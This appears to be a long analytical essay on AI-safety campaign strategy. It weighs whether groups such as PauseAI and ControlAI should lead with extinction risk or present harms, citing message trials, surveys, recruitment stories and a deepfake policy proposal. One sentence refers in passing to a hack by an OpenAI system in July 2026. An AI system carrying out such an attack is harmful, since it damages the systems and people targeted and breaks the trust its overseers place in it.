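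Funding is the most direct test of whether the extinction warnings hurt AI ethics groups, and the field doesn't appear to have lost its funders. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. Gebru's research institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations plan slowly, and grants made in 2023 can't show what happened later. The figures also don't refute AlgorithmWatch's complaint about imbalance, because a group can receive more money every year and still be tiny beside a field with $336 million from a single funder.

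The strong version of the charge, that warnings of extinction made the public and politicians forget people already suffering, has little support. A weaker version, that ethics groups would have had more money and more of ministers' time if nobody had mentioned extinction, is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened. How much any such loss matters depends on the size of the danger. If there is no risk of extinction, the time ministers spend on it is wasted. If the risk is 1 in 6, as PauseAI US estimates, ethics groups could lose some attention without anyone having done wrong.

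### Second place

Opinion polls and search data don't address the complaint of co-optation, which is about how one group treats another. The complaint begins with how harms are ranked. Müller and Spielkamp object to a calculation common among longtermists, who hold that the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, and the product is so large that anyone who accepts the calculation must always put harms to living people second. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the two camps could in theory learn from each other, but that "one framework is designed to override the other", and that genuine dialogue is impossible while such frameworks dominate.

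Whittaker makes a similar complaint. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes her as saying that AI already threatens people including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a danger that affects everybody implies that their troubles "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

Giving up longtermism wouldn't remove the ranking, though. A 1 in 6 chance that all eight billion people alive today die is about 1.3 billion expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. AlgorithmWatch would reply that "1 in 6" is an average of experts' guesses, not a measured probability, and that human rights aren't quantities that can be outweighed. The doubt about the number is fair, but a campaigner who thought the true figure was 1 in 60 would still put extinction first, and few people who fear extinction could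 honestly promise to treat a biased hiring program as equally important.

Nobody accuses the Algorithmic Justice League of exploitation for ranking extinction low. The grievance arises when a group uses a cause that it ranks second. Suppose someone has made a pornographic deepfake of a woman. An extinction-focused group that ignores her could be accused of drawing attention away from cases like hers. Inviting her to speak at its rally would answer that accusation by bringing her case more attention. But the rally's main demand is a treaty on superintelligence, which won't remove the images, and the organisers may privately see her as a way to interest the crowd in extinction. John Sherman's "side roads" and PauseAI UK's "stepping stone" are sensible advice on how to hold a conversation, but to someone who has worked on deepfakes for ten years, they could sound like an admission that campaigners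 raise the issue only to move on to another.

Safety campaigners who lead with present harms could still divert attention and money from the people who know most about those harms. A journalist writing about chatbots and suicide usually wants to quote one campaigner, and a foundation may have one grant for the subject. If a well-funded newcomer gets both, the people with the most knowledge lose out even though the harm gets more attention.

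### Refusing and accepting

Potential partners have had mixed reactions, but several have knowingly accepted joint work. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which is closer to an AI ethics group than the unions are, signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration beside PauseAI and ControlAI. Public Citizen went to court in November alongside a group founded to make advanced AI safe. Buolamwini warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts money and lawmakers' attention, yet in 2024 she signed an open letter against deepfakes alongside people who fear extinction. She gave up nothing by signing, since the letter asked for a law she would have wanted anyway.

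The petition for the declaration shows how hard it is to recognise co-optation from outside. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) says the people behind the declaration asked the campaign group to help make it the largest public campaign on AI in history. The page mentions AI that might "wipe us out", then turns to spying, addicted children, propaganda and energy bills. It doesn't spell out the declaration's ban on superintelligence, so many people will probably sign without knowing about it. A critic could say this uses popular grievances to promote an unpopular cause. But Ekō signed the declaration itself, runs the petition under its own name, and keeps the signatories' addresses for "this and similar campaigns", so it isn't obvious who, if anyone, was using whom.

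Few refusals are documented. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions people who reject bridging the divide, but it judges them a minority and doesn't name them because the subject is so sensitive. AlgorithmWatch has explained why it thinks dialogue is impossible for now, but that isn't the same as turning down an invitation. sayyesdono had a low opinion of PauseAI and was uneasy that it was presented as an equal partner, but went to the march anyway and liked seeing the different groups come together. No well-documented case has emerged of an AI ethics group leaving a joint campaign because it felt used. This is weak evidence that such partnerships go well, because groups that distrust each other rarely start a joint campaign, and those that decline usually do so in private.

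In 2023 a few critics said cooperation would be easier if people worried about extinction acknowledged that talking about it benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Extinction-focused groups could do that now without changing their demands. Fight for the Future's request is harder to meet. It asks for laws that don't undermine open-source models, which anybody can download and alter, or strengthen the largest companies. But a pause would have to cover open-source developers too, because a superintelligence that anyone can download is no safer than one that belongs to Google.

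## Which messages move people to act

Opening with present harms risks a quarrel with AI ethics groups, so campaigners have little reason to do it unless it brings in more people. Two research teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, have directly compared warnings about different AI harms, and warnings of extinction came last in both tests. This is the best evidence that campaigners should start with something else. But both teams measured people's reactions during a survey, and a group focused on extinction needs some of those people to still be turning up a year later.

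### Worry, willingness and action

Many people are already worried about AI. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points to large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast, although they don't yet see the issue as extremely important. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found limited knowledge of AI but widespread pessimism about its effect on work. They wanted to know why, despite this pessimism, AI hadn't become a strongly polarising political issue.

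A message can change people's opinions without making them willing to act, and people who are willing to act often don't. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, measured attitudes, willingness to act and action. They work for Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. They gave about 3,500 British adults either an unrelated text or one of five short texts defending the right to protest. All five improved people's attitudes to protest rights, and three made people more willing to act. Only one changed what people did, raising the share who clicked through to a real petition, or to a tool for contacting their MP, by two percentage points.

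That text described protests that had achieved something. A text about corporate power changed people's attitudes the most but didn't noticeably change their behaviour. This is probably because 73% of people in Britain think protest rarely, if ever, makes a difference.

If AI is similar, campaigners who argue about which harm to put first may be neglecting whether readers think signing will do any good. Adding ControlAI's list of supportive lawmakers to a leaflet might help more than choosing a better harm to lead with. Extinction warnings have a particular problem, because someone who believes them may also conclude that a petition can't prevent extinction.

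People are also poor judges of what will move them. Ganga Shreedhar, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), ran a field trial with Extinction Rebellion that reached over 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that a gentle and polite message about climate change would motivate them, but according to LSE, urgent instructions beside pictures of climate damage did best in the trial. The American test of AI messages relied on people's own predictions, while the British one also gave them something to sign.

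### The British trial

In a trial reported in March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The lab had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable comparisons afterwards. On its index of mobilisation, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

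The environmental text scored exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. Extinction's score of 14 therefore probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Extinction came last but still scored above zero, so zero probably stands for a baseline, such as people who had read nothing about AI's harms. If so, the extinction text had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one.

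The index gives only the relative size of the effects. The extinction text scored a seventh as high as the environmental text, and the scores would be the same whether the two texts raised willingness to act by 2 and 14 points or by 0.2 and 1.4. A campaigner who chose extinction would give up a lot of support in the first case and hardly any in the second. The index is therefore good evidence about how the harms rank, but much weaker evidence about how much a group loses by choosing the wrong one.

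The lab also gave participants a chance to act, and by the end of the study more than a quarter had signed a petition for AI regulation. That figure combines all participants, so it can't show which harm led people to sign.

Small differences between harms would have been hard to detect anyway. The lab planned eight experimental groups in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. If the final trial kept to eight, each had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of them signing, two groups would have had to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In the lab's later study of protest rights, the one successful text produced a gap of two percentage points.

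Messages about environmental harm may have done so well because people can fight the harm locally. A proposed data centre has an address, and a planning committee decides on it on a set date. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a proposed data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Transformer found that people on the London march in February often brought up data centres and water, and another group had coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend.

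Extinction-focused groups can't explain the danger they care about any better with the harm at the top of the index than with job losses. If a data centre's owner recycled the water and paid for its own power, many of the neighbours would be satisfied, but the models trained inside would be no easier to control. Blocking data centres does limit the computing power available for AI, but a company refused in one county can apply in the next, and a movement for clean water has no obvious reason to follow it there.

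### The weapons result

Another finding from the same lab seems to contradict the index, in which the environment comes top. Transformer reported that the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat is autonomous weapons, which are drones and other weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human oversight.

One result is about how threatening AI looks, and the other is about what people will do. Someone in Leeds can be horrified by autonomous drones but have no idea whom to complain to. A data centre at the end of her road may worry her less, but she can go to a meeting about it.

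The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter that follows opposition to AI, summarises the research as showing that AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern "and therefore" is the most likely to prompt protest. The index gives reason to doubt that inference. The London march is a small example. It took place in a week when a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated the news about AI, and Transformer's reporter expected everyone to bring it up, but the marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following it.

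### The American test

Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would do most to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would do least.

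This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give nearly everything a high mark. A message scores above zero if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. Among the topics, jobs had the highest average score, followed by children, and the three messages about children scored about the same. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly well. People were more likely to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, the last of which scored lowest.

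The paper charts the margins and bases its conclusions on the order of the messages. Because 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, that order is unlikely to be due to sampling error, at least for these 18 messages.

The test shows that Americans prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction, but not whether either would get anyone to act, because it forced people to choose between messages. A woman would have had to name 15 winners even if none of the messages would have got her to write to her senator, and 15 losers even if all of them would have.

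Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to discuss a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. One clumsy line about extinction could have hurt that theme too. The researchers say the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but they accept that they could test only a few messages.

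The paper's abstract also slightly overstates the result by ranking existential risk last "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it is the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young adults often have more time to volunteer, so this exception could matter more than its size suggests.

The researchers have a stake in the subject. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI's risks. Jai Bhambra works for the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The result supports the kind of campaign that Seismic favours, and the paper describes the test as validating an argument already made. But the researchers also take the possibility of extinction seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that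 people respond to it. A British lab using a different method also put extinction last, which makes it hard to attribute the result to who ran the test.

### Jobs in the two tests

Much of the difference between the American and British results comes from the tests covering different subjects. Jobs won in America but scored only 58 in Britain, where the environment won. The American test had no messages about the environment. Among the subjects that both tests covered, at least roughly, jobs ranked above relationships or children, and extinction ranked below both.

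Some of the difference may still be real. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made job losses feel especially close to Americans in late 2025. They also point out that workers in much of Europe have stronger legal protection. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. Someone who thinks this way could choose the jobs message as the most compelling of four and respond only by signing up for a course.

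Asking people what worries them is not a reliable way to tell which messages will move them to act. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). In the British trial, however, jobs scored well above relationships.

"Relationships" may be too broad a category, however. In Seismic's survey, 69% of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about a friendship with one. The British trial tested relationships in general, without singling out children, so its result of 38 doesn't show how well campaigns about chatbots and teenagers would work. The American messages on children are better evidence for that. Deepfakes weren't among the six American themes.

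### Is concern about losing control falling?

Some people who want to lead with present harms cite a Seismic figure that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If the figure is right, people became less concerned while campaigners were issuing more warnings about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe the trend differently, although two of them work for Seismic. Citing Seismic's survey among others, they write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%. The two claims can't both be true of the same question. Seismic carried out its five-country survey in a single month, so a fall over two years must come from comparing it with an earlier poll. Different wording or a different set of countries could produce a large drop even if nobody changed their mind.

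The steadier figure isn't good news for extinction-focused groups either. If three in five people were concerned all along, a lack of concern was never the problem, and another campaign to raise concern may not achieve much.

### An hour at Harvard

The main evidence for arguing directly about extinction comes from a public talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026, based on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

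People answered anonymously on their phones. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

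Newcomers moved most, as this table of changes by previous knowledge of the subject makes clear.

| Had heard or read about the danger | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their answers, so their row is weak evidence. The first row suggests that people who hear the argument properly for the first time don't always dismiss it, although the theory about avoiding thoughts of death predicts that they would. These newcomers also became more confident in their estimates.

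This was an unusual audience, though. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began the typical member put the risk at around 50%. When researchers asked AI experts a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. No comparison group heard a different talk, some people may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, and the speaker helped to write the paper. Nobody recorded whether anyone joined a group or wrote to Congress afterwards.

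The lecture is evidence about what happens when a campaigner has somebody's attention for an hour. Most people who take a survey would never have gone to it, so it doesn't contradict the message tests. It fits Soares's view that listeners can take the blunt version, and Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines warning of extinction raise people's estimates of that danger.

### Bringing a distant danger closer

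An exercise longer than a sentence in a survey but shorter than an hour-long session at Harvard might work better than either. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps people write a short story about how a future event would affect their own lives. The event was cuts to American science funding in a test with 1,007 people, and cyberattacks against satellites in a test with 894. Other participants read a story by an expert on the same subject.

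People felt the danger was closer when they wrote their own story than when they read the expert's. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers.) Attitudes to policy shifted by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellites. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. Attitudes also shifted more among people who knew little about either subject beforehand.

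Extinction from AI resembles the satellites more than the science budget, because most people know little about it and the parties haven't yet taken fixed sides. A good personal story might therefore work for superintelligence too. But people can picture the consequences of a satellite failure, such as a phone that won't give directions. It's harder to write six minutes of plausible detail about human extinction, and the experiment didn't test anything like that.

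### What people thought they were supporting

The petition in the British trial was for AI regulation, so someone who wanted limits on water use and someone who wanted a treaty against superintelligence could both have signed it. In the American test, people imagined signing a petition or contacting a representative, but not about any particular law. This hardly matters for a group that wants safety tests for chatbots. But PauseAI wants something much more demanding, and a text that persuades many people to sign a petition for "regulation" might persuade few to sign one for a pause.

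The choice of petition could even change which message works best. A reader who has just learned that a data centre will raise her electricity bill has a reason to sign for regulation, but may find a worldwide halt to advanced AI absurdly disproportionate. Someone who has just read about extinction might think regulation too weak to be worth signing for. A study could test this by giving every group the same two petitions, one for general rules and one for a treaty, and comparing the signatures.

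The news also affects which messages move people. Social Change Lab's researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was at its height. The American test took place two months after the press reported Adam Raine's suicide. Both studies came before the hack by an OpenAI system in July 2026 and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown that September. Those events might have helped the extinction message more than any rewording could, so a ranking from last winter may be a poor guide to what a leaflet should lead with this winter.

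### Fewer recruits, more campaigners

Both tests compared messages by their effect on the average person. That's the right measure for a group that wants a million signatures, but PauseAI UK relies on about 100 volunteers. A message could have no effect on nearly everyone and still be the best way to recruit another hundred.

In this invented example, a group prints two leaflets, one about children and one about extinction, and 10,000 people read each.

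| Invented figures | Children leaflet | Extinction leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the leaflet | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sign the petition | 400 | 100 |
| Come to a meeting | 40 | 30 |
| Still volunteering a year later | 8 | 15 |

The children leaflet drew 400 signatures and the extinction leaflet drew 100, so a survey that counted only signatures would rate the children leaflet four times as effective. A year later, the extinction leaflet had produced 15 volunteers and the children leaflet 8, because 15% of the people who signed about extinction stayed, compared with 2% of those who signed about children. With a quarter of the signatures, the extinction leaflet produces more volunteers only if its signers are more than four times as likely to stay. If 5% of the people who signed about children had stayed, the children leaflet would have produced 20 volunteers and led in both signatures and volunteers.

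The real figures are unknown, but there is some reason to think they might look like this. Trippenbach and colleagues, who consider committed campaigners unusual, also remark that early warnings of mortal danger first moved those campaigners to act. If one American in a hundred would react the same way, a sample of 1,063 would include about 11 of them, too few for their enthusiasm to show in the average.

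Seismic looked for promising minorities differently, by sorting the people in its five-country survey into 20 segments and picking out five whose members tend to take civic action and either worry about AI or have jobs exposed to it. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, vote, sign petitions and see AI as one more threat alongside climate change. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million, use AI eagerly, go to more protests than most people and fear for their own jobs. Seismic calls these five segments the easiest to mobilise. That's a sensible guess, but Seismic chose them partly because they were already active, and it didn't test which message would bring them into a campaign about AI.

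The two leaflets also suit different purposes. A minister deciding whether to meet a delegation will notice 400 signatures before 15 volunteers, but the volunteers will collect next year's signatures, organise the march and attend meetings with MPs. A group with plenty of organisers but no public support should probably print the children leaflet. One with a long mailing list but nobody to run the stall might be better off with the extinction leaflet.

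Testing this properly would take many more people than either team surveyed. Even with 10,000 readers per leaflet, a difference of 15 volunteers against 8 could easily be luck. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, a group would need about 37,000 readers per leaflet and would have to track them for a year. Reaching that many people is feasible, since Shreedhar's trial with Extinction Rebellion reached more than four times that total on Facebook.

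## Whether people who join over other harms take up the concern about extinction

In the invented leaflet figures, eight people who had signed up out of concern for children were still volunteering a year later. An extinction-focused group would want to know whether those eight had come to fear superintelligence or still cared only about chatbots.

Campaigners who want to lead with present harms are counting on the people they recruit that way to take up the concern about extinction later, but hardly anyone has checked how often this happens. The evidence is mostly volunteers' recollections and some interviews with worried parents, plus research on other causes, which may not apply to AI safety.

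### The vegan comparison

The PauseAI organiser who wants extinction "front-and-centre" used to think almost the opposite. The organiser believed that people who go vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral case for it as well, and expected people who supported a pause for other reasons to start worrying about extinction in the same way. More people will listen to a complaint about copyright than to a forecast of human extinction, so leading with other harms looked like the more efficient way to recruit.

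Vegans might change in this way because the argument that killing animals is wrong is easier to accept after giving up meat. While a woman still eats meat, accepting it means admitting that she is doing wrong herself. Once she has stopped for the climate's sake, she can accept it without changing her diet, and she has probably met other vegans who make it. An illustrator who joins PauseAI to protect her income also meets people who worry about extinction, but their belief is much less comfortable to adopt, because she would have to accept that everyone she knows might die.

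It isn't clear that vegans change like this. In 2014 Faunalytics, which does research for animal charities, surveyed more than 11,000 American adults and found that about five in six of those who had ever become vegetarian or vegan had gone back to eating meat. People who had kept to the diet tended to have several reasons, including animals and the environment, whereas most of those who had lapsed gave health as their only reason. Those who kept to the diet may have picked up new reasons over time, or people who started with several reasons may have been more likely to keep to it. If the second explanation is right, the organiser mistook a difference in who stays for a change in people's reasons.

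### A year of trying

The organiser gave up the theory after about a year at PauseAI's international body. The organiser had found a Facebook group of about 80,000 people called Artists Against Generative AI, whose administrators agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. A few media campaigns about copyright also drew little attention, and the organiser still doesn't know why.

Facebook shows a post to only some of a group's members, so 80,000 overstates how many people saw the material. If 4,000 people saw it and none responded, the true response rate was probably below 1 in 1,300. That is a poor result, but a pause would have left existing image generators running, so a different proposal might have drawn more responses.

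The organiser also concluded that success would have taken PauseAI in the wrong direction. A critic of PauseAI's alliances had earlier explained how a copyright campaign could do this. The critic wrote that the largest AI companies were already negotiating deals with big copyright owners, while small independent research groups relied on free datasets. A copyright victory could therefore leave the largest companies training much as before, with fewer rivals, and hardly anyone thinks image generators threaten human survival.

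Neither conclusion tests the vegan comparison. No artists joined, so the failure is evidence about recruitment but not about whether recruits later change their minds. The worry about direction partly assumes that they wouldn't, since starting with copyright would matter less if recruits later turned to superintelligence. The organiser had good reasons to stop spending time on artists, but the theory is about as uncertain as it was before the year's work.

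The organiser was replying to a newcomer who had suggested starting with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, so that small victories would give people the momentum to take on extinction. The newcomer, a biomedicine graduate, had started reading about AI after hearing of a 2023 letter about extinction, but was proposing a gentler route for other people. After reading the reply, the newcomer moved slightly away from the idea.

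### The Australian half

A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join the chapter are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The director sees a real danger that PauseAI will become simply an anti-AI group.

PauseAI's international body had no success when it looked for people with other grievances, yet in the organiser's experience such people turn up at the Australian chapter even though it talks mainly about extinction. This may be because a group with "pause" in its name attracts anyone who wants AI to slow down, and because people who seek out such a group are much more willing to join than people who scroll past a post. If so, a group can recruit people who care about jobs or data centres without mentioning either in its leaflets.

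The chapter deals with the mixture by keeping its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone brings up data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. The chapter shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can accompany beginners to a first meeting with a politician or go in their place. A volunteer in Tasmania who was offered a meeting after sending a single letter asked one of the chapter's founders to attend.

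That seems a sensible arrangement for a small chapter in which a few people do most of the talking. It would be harder to maintain if thousands of members were writing to politicians in their own words. The arrangement also works whether or not anybody changes their mind. The director's estimate describes people as they join, so it can't show what they think a year later.

One of PauseAI's leaders says the engaged volunteers they know are deeply convinced that humanity is on the edge of a precipice. PauseAI may have convinced these volunteers, or they may have been convinced when they joined, and people who weren't may have left. At least one was already convinced. He was a software developer who learned about advanced AI from podcasts in 2025 but did nothing about it until he watched a talk on surviving superintelligence in January 2026. In February he went to PauseAI's conference in Brussels,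 where he met people with the same fear for the first time, and by March he had quit his job to volunteer full time.

### Fear of losing power

Some complaints about AI are much more closely related to the concern about extinction than copyright is. One is "disempowerment", the campaigners' term for people gradually losing their say over their own lives and societies as machines take over more of the work and the decisions. The full-time volunteer who defended the London march thought that people who fear this were already partway to accepting the argument about extinction.

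That is plausible, and it makes disempowerment a more promising way to lead people to concern about extinction than most present harms. Someone who expects AI to end up in charge already accepts much of the argument and mainly needs to hear why it might kill people, whereas the illustrator would need to hear the argument from the beginning.

But people who fear losing power don't all fear losing it to the same thing. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's "loss of control", for instance, was about AI being introduced without people having asked for it, a worry that leads more naturally to a citizens' assembly than to a treaty on superintelligence. Campaigners who want to use the fear of disempowerment to raise concern about extinction would have to explain early on that machines might take control, even from the companies that own them. One volunteer's impression of a crowd doesn't show how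 many people would come to share that concern.

### Parents who started with extinction

By September 2026 some people had come to fear extinction without first being drawn in by concern about other harms. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

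*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes how Molly Kinder stopped in the street when she read warnings like these on her phone after taking her children to school. Kinder had left her job as a researcher at Brookings to start an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs, so she was already working on one of the present harms that campaigners hope will lead people to worry about extinction. But she says she reacted "as a mother", and what stopped her was the insiders' warnings rather than anything she had learned about employment. Her work may still have helped, since somebody who knew less about AI might have taken the posts for a stunt.

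Other parents had no such background. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the same report, describes Liz Black, a writer outside Philadelphia. She thought for a long time about climate change before having a child, but she wasn't thinking about superintelligent computers when her son was born three and a half years ago. Now the fear of them is constantly on her mind. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop the development of AI.

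These parents don't fit neatly on either side of the argument about what to say first, because they feared extinction as a danger to particular children. Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because listeners can't connect them to their own lives, but these parents made the connection themselves. A leaflet could make it for readers by asking whether their daughter will live to grow up. That question is about both children and extinction, so the campaign wouldn't have to change the subject later. The message tests compared children and extinction as separate themes, so they provide little evidence about a leaflet like that.

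Kinder wants to organise mothers and has suggested a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. The name recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose founder had lost a daughter to a drunk driver. Members of Kinder's group would be campaigning before they had lost anyone, and fear may not keep people going for years as grief can.

The CNN report doesn't show how common such parents are, because a journalist who looks for frightened parents will find some even if they are rare. Kalaycı also mentions a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, but far fewer have gone to Washington about it. Some of the parents also worried about what AI is doing to children now, and that worry may have come first. Still, Black's story is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people can only come to worry about extinction through a smaller concern.

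### How activists acquire their reasons

Research on the American anti-abortion movement supports the entry-point argument better than the evidence on vegans does. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed activists in the movement. Many had become involved before they held firm views on abortion, often because someone they knew took them along, and they formed their convictions by taking part. Some had even supported abortion rights before.

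If people can acquire beliefs about abortion in this way, they can probably acquire beliefs about superintelligence too. But Munson's recruits had joined groups that worked on abortion and heard the case against it at every meeting, so they hadn't moved from one issue to another. The closest equivalent for AI would be a man with no strong opinions who goes to a PauseAI meeting because his sister is going. Someone who joins a campaign about deepfakes, and hears the other members talk about deepfakes, has no particular reason to end up worrying about extinction. Munson's interviews also relied on people's memories of what they used to think.

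Large turnouts are impressive evidence of anger, but campaigners shouldn't assume that they lead people to worry about extinction. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the London march with the Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, and adds that some town halls about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. But the Pennsylvania petitioners won, so they had little reason to keep meeting, and signing a petition doesn't bring them into contact with people who fear extinction. A smaller event with a second meeting the following week might persuade more people to take up that concern.

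### A survey that could settle it

The volunteers' stories leave out the people who quit, who would be the most useful to hear from. Someone who joined over copyright and quit after two meetings about superintelligence is unlikely to write about it on a forum about AI risk. Even an accurate count of current members' concerns could wrongly suggest that people had changed their minds. Suppose 100 people join over lost jobs, and extinction is already the main concern of 10 of them. A year later 20 are left, including 8 of those 10. If nobody has changed their mind, extinction is now the main concern of 40% of the group, up from 10%.

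PauseAI could avoid this mistake by surveying people when they sign up, before their first meeting, and again after three months and a year, including those who have left. Each person would rank their worries about AI and say whether they would still want a pause if their top worry were resolved. The second question matters because a recruit could keep ranking jobs first but come to support a treaty for reasons that a better jobs policy wouldn't remove, which would give PauseAI most of what it wanted from that recruit.

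News would complicate the results, because someone who joined over jobs in August 2026 and by October feared extinction might have been influenced by Coxon's post, not by PauseAI. To separate the two influences, PauseAI could invite a random half of its new recruits to an evening about superintelligence in their first month, while the other half carried on with the issue that brought them in. Both halves would see the same news. With about 200 people in each half, all of whom answered the later questions, the survey would have a good chance of detecting the difference if 20% of one half and 10% of the other came to put extinction first. PauseAI has thousands of supporters and volunteers, so it could run this test, though its Australian chapter probably couldn't.

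The survey should also ask people who left why they did. If most of them stopped coming after the evening about superintelligence, an organiser might decide to hold that evening later in the year, or to mention extinction on the leaflet so that fewer people are surprised.

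## Whether lawmakers need a present harm as the way in

PauseAI can wait a year to see whether its recruits change their minds, but a policy adviser who wants an MP's support may get only 45 minutes. Many people in AI safety have assumed that she should spend that time on a harm the MP already cares about. ControlAI's record is a rough test of that assumption, because the group campaigned against deepfakes in Britain for about six months and later began warning lawmakers about extinction. Many lawmakers were willing to hear the warning, and even to put their names to it, without first being told about deepfakes. But Parliament has since passed laws about deepfakes and none about superintelligence.

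### Why Connor Leahy started with deepfakes

Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's work in the United States, was running an AI safety company called Conjecture when he went to Davos during the World Economic Forum in January 2024. He thought humanity might have one, two or five years left to deal with AI, but not ten. He still planned to talk about deepfakes, and explained why in a TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*.

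Nearly everyone agrees that deepfakes are bad, so politicians could act on them without much of a fight. Leahy also thought that deepfakes and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) pose the same kind of problem for lawmakers, because in both cases the law has to reach the people who build the technology as well as those who misuse it. Governments already treat child abuse images this way, prosecuting people who produce, distribute and host them as well as people who look at them. Leahy wanted anyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system that can make deepfakes to be liable for the harm, and possibly to face criminal charges.

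The interviewer objected that investigators often can't tell which system made an image. Leahy replied that they wouldn't have to catch every developer, because even a modest chance of punishment would give researchers a reason not to post better deepfake tools online, which they can now do without risk.

John Sherman's argument about "side roads" relies on the hope that people will move from one subject to another, whereas Leahy was hoping to extend a legal principle. An MP could vote for Leahy's deepfake law without thinking about superintelligence and still help to establish that AI developers must answer for what their systems do. This avoids the objection that deepfakes teach people about malicious users and not about loss of control. But it works only if the law applies to developers, and Leahy himself worried about laws that have "symbolic value" and achieve nothing.

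### Six months against deepfakes

ControlAI published a detailed version of the idea on 31 January. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) defines a deepfake as a voice, image or video that AI generates without consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real, which leaves out satire and parody. The proposal had duties for everyone in the supply chain:

- Anyone who created or spread a deepfake would commit a crime, and the people harmed could sue.
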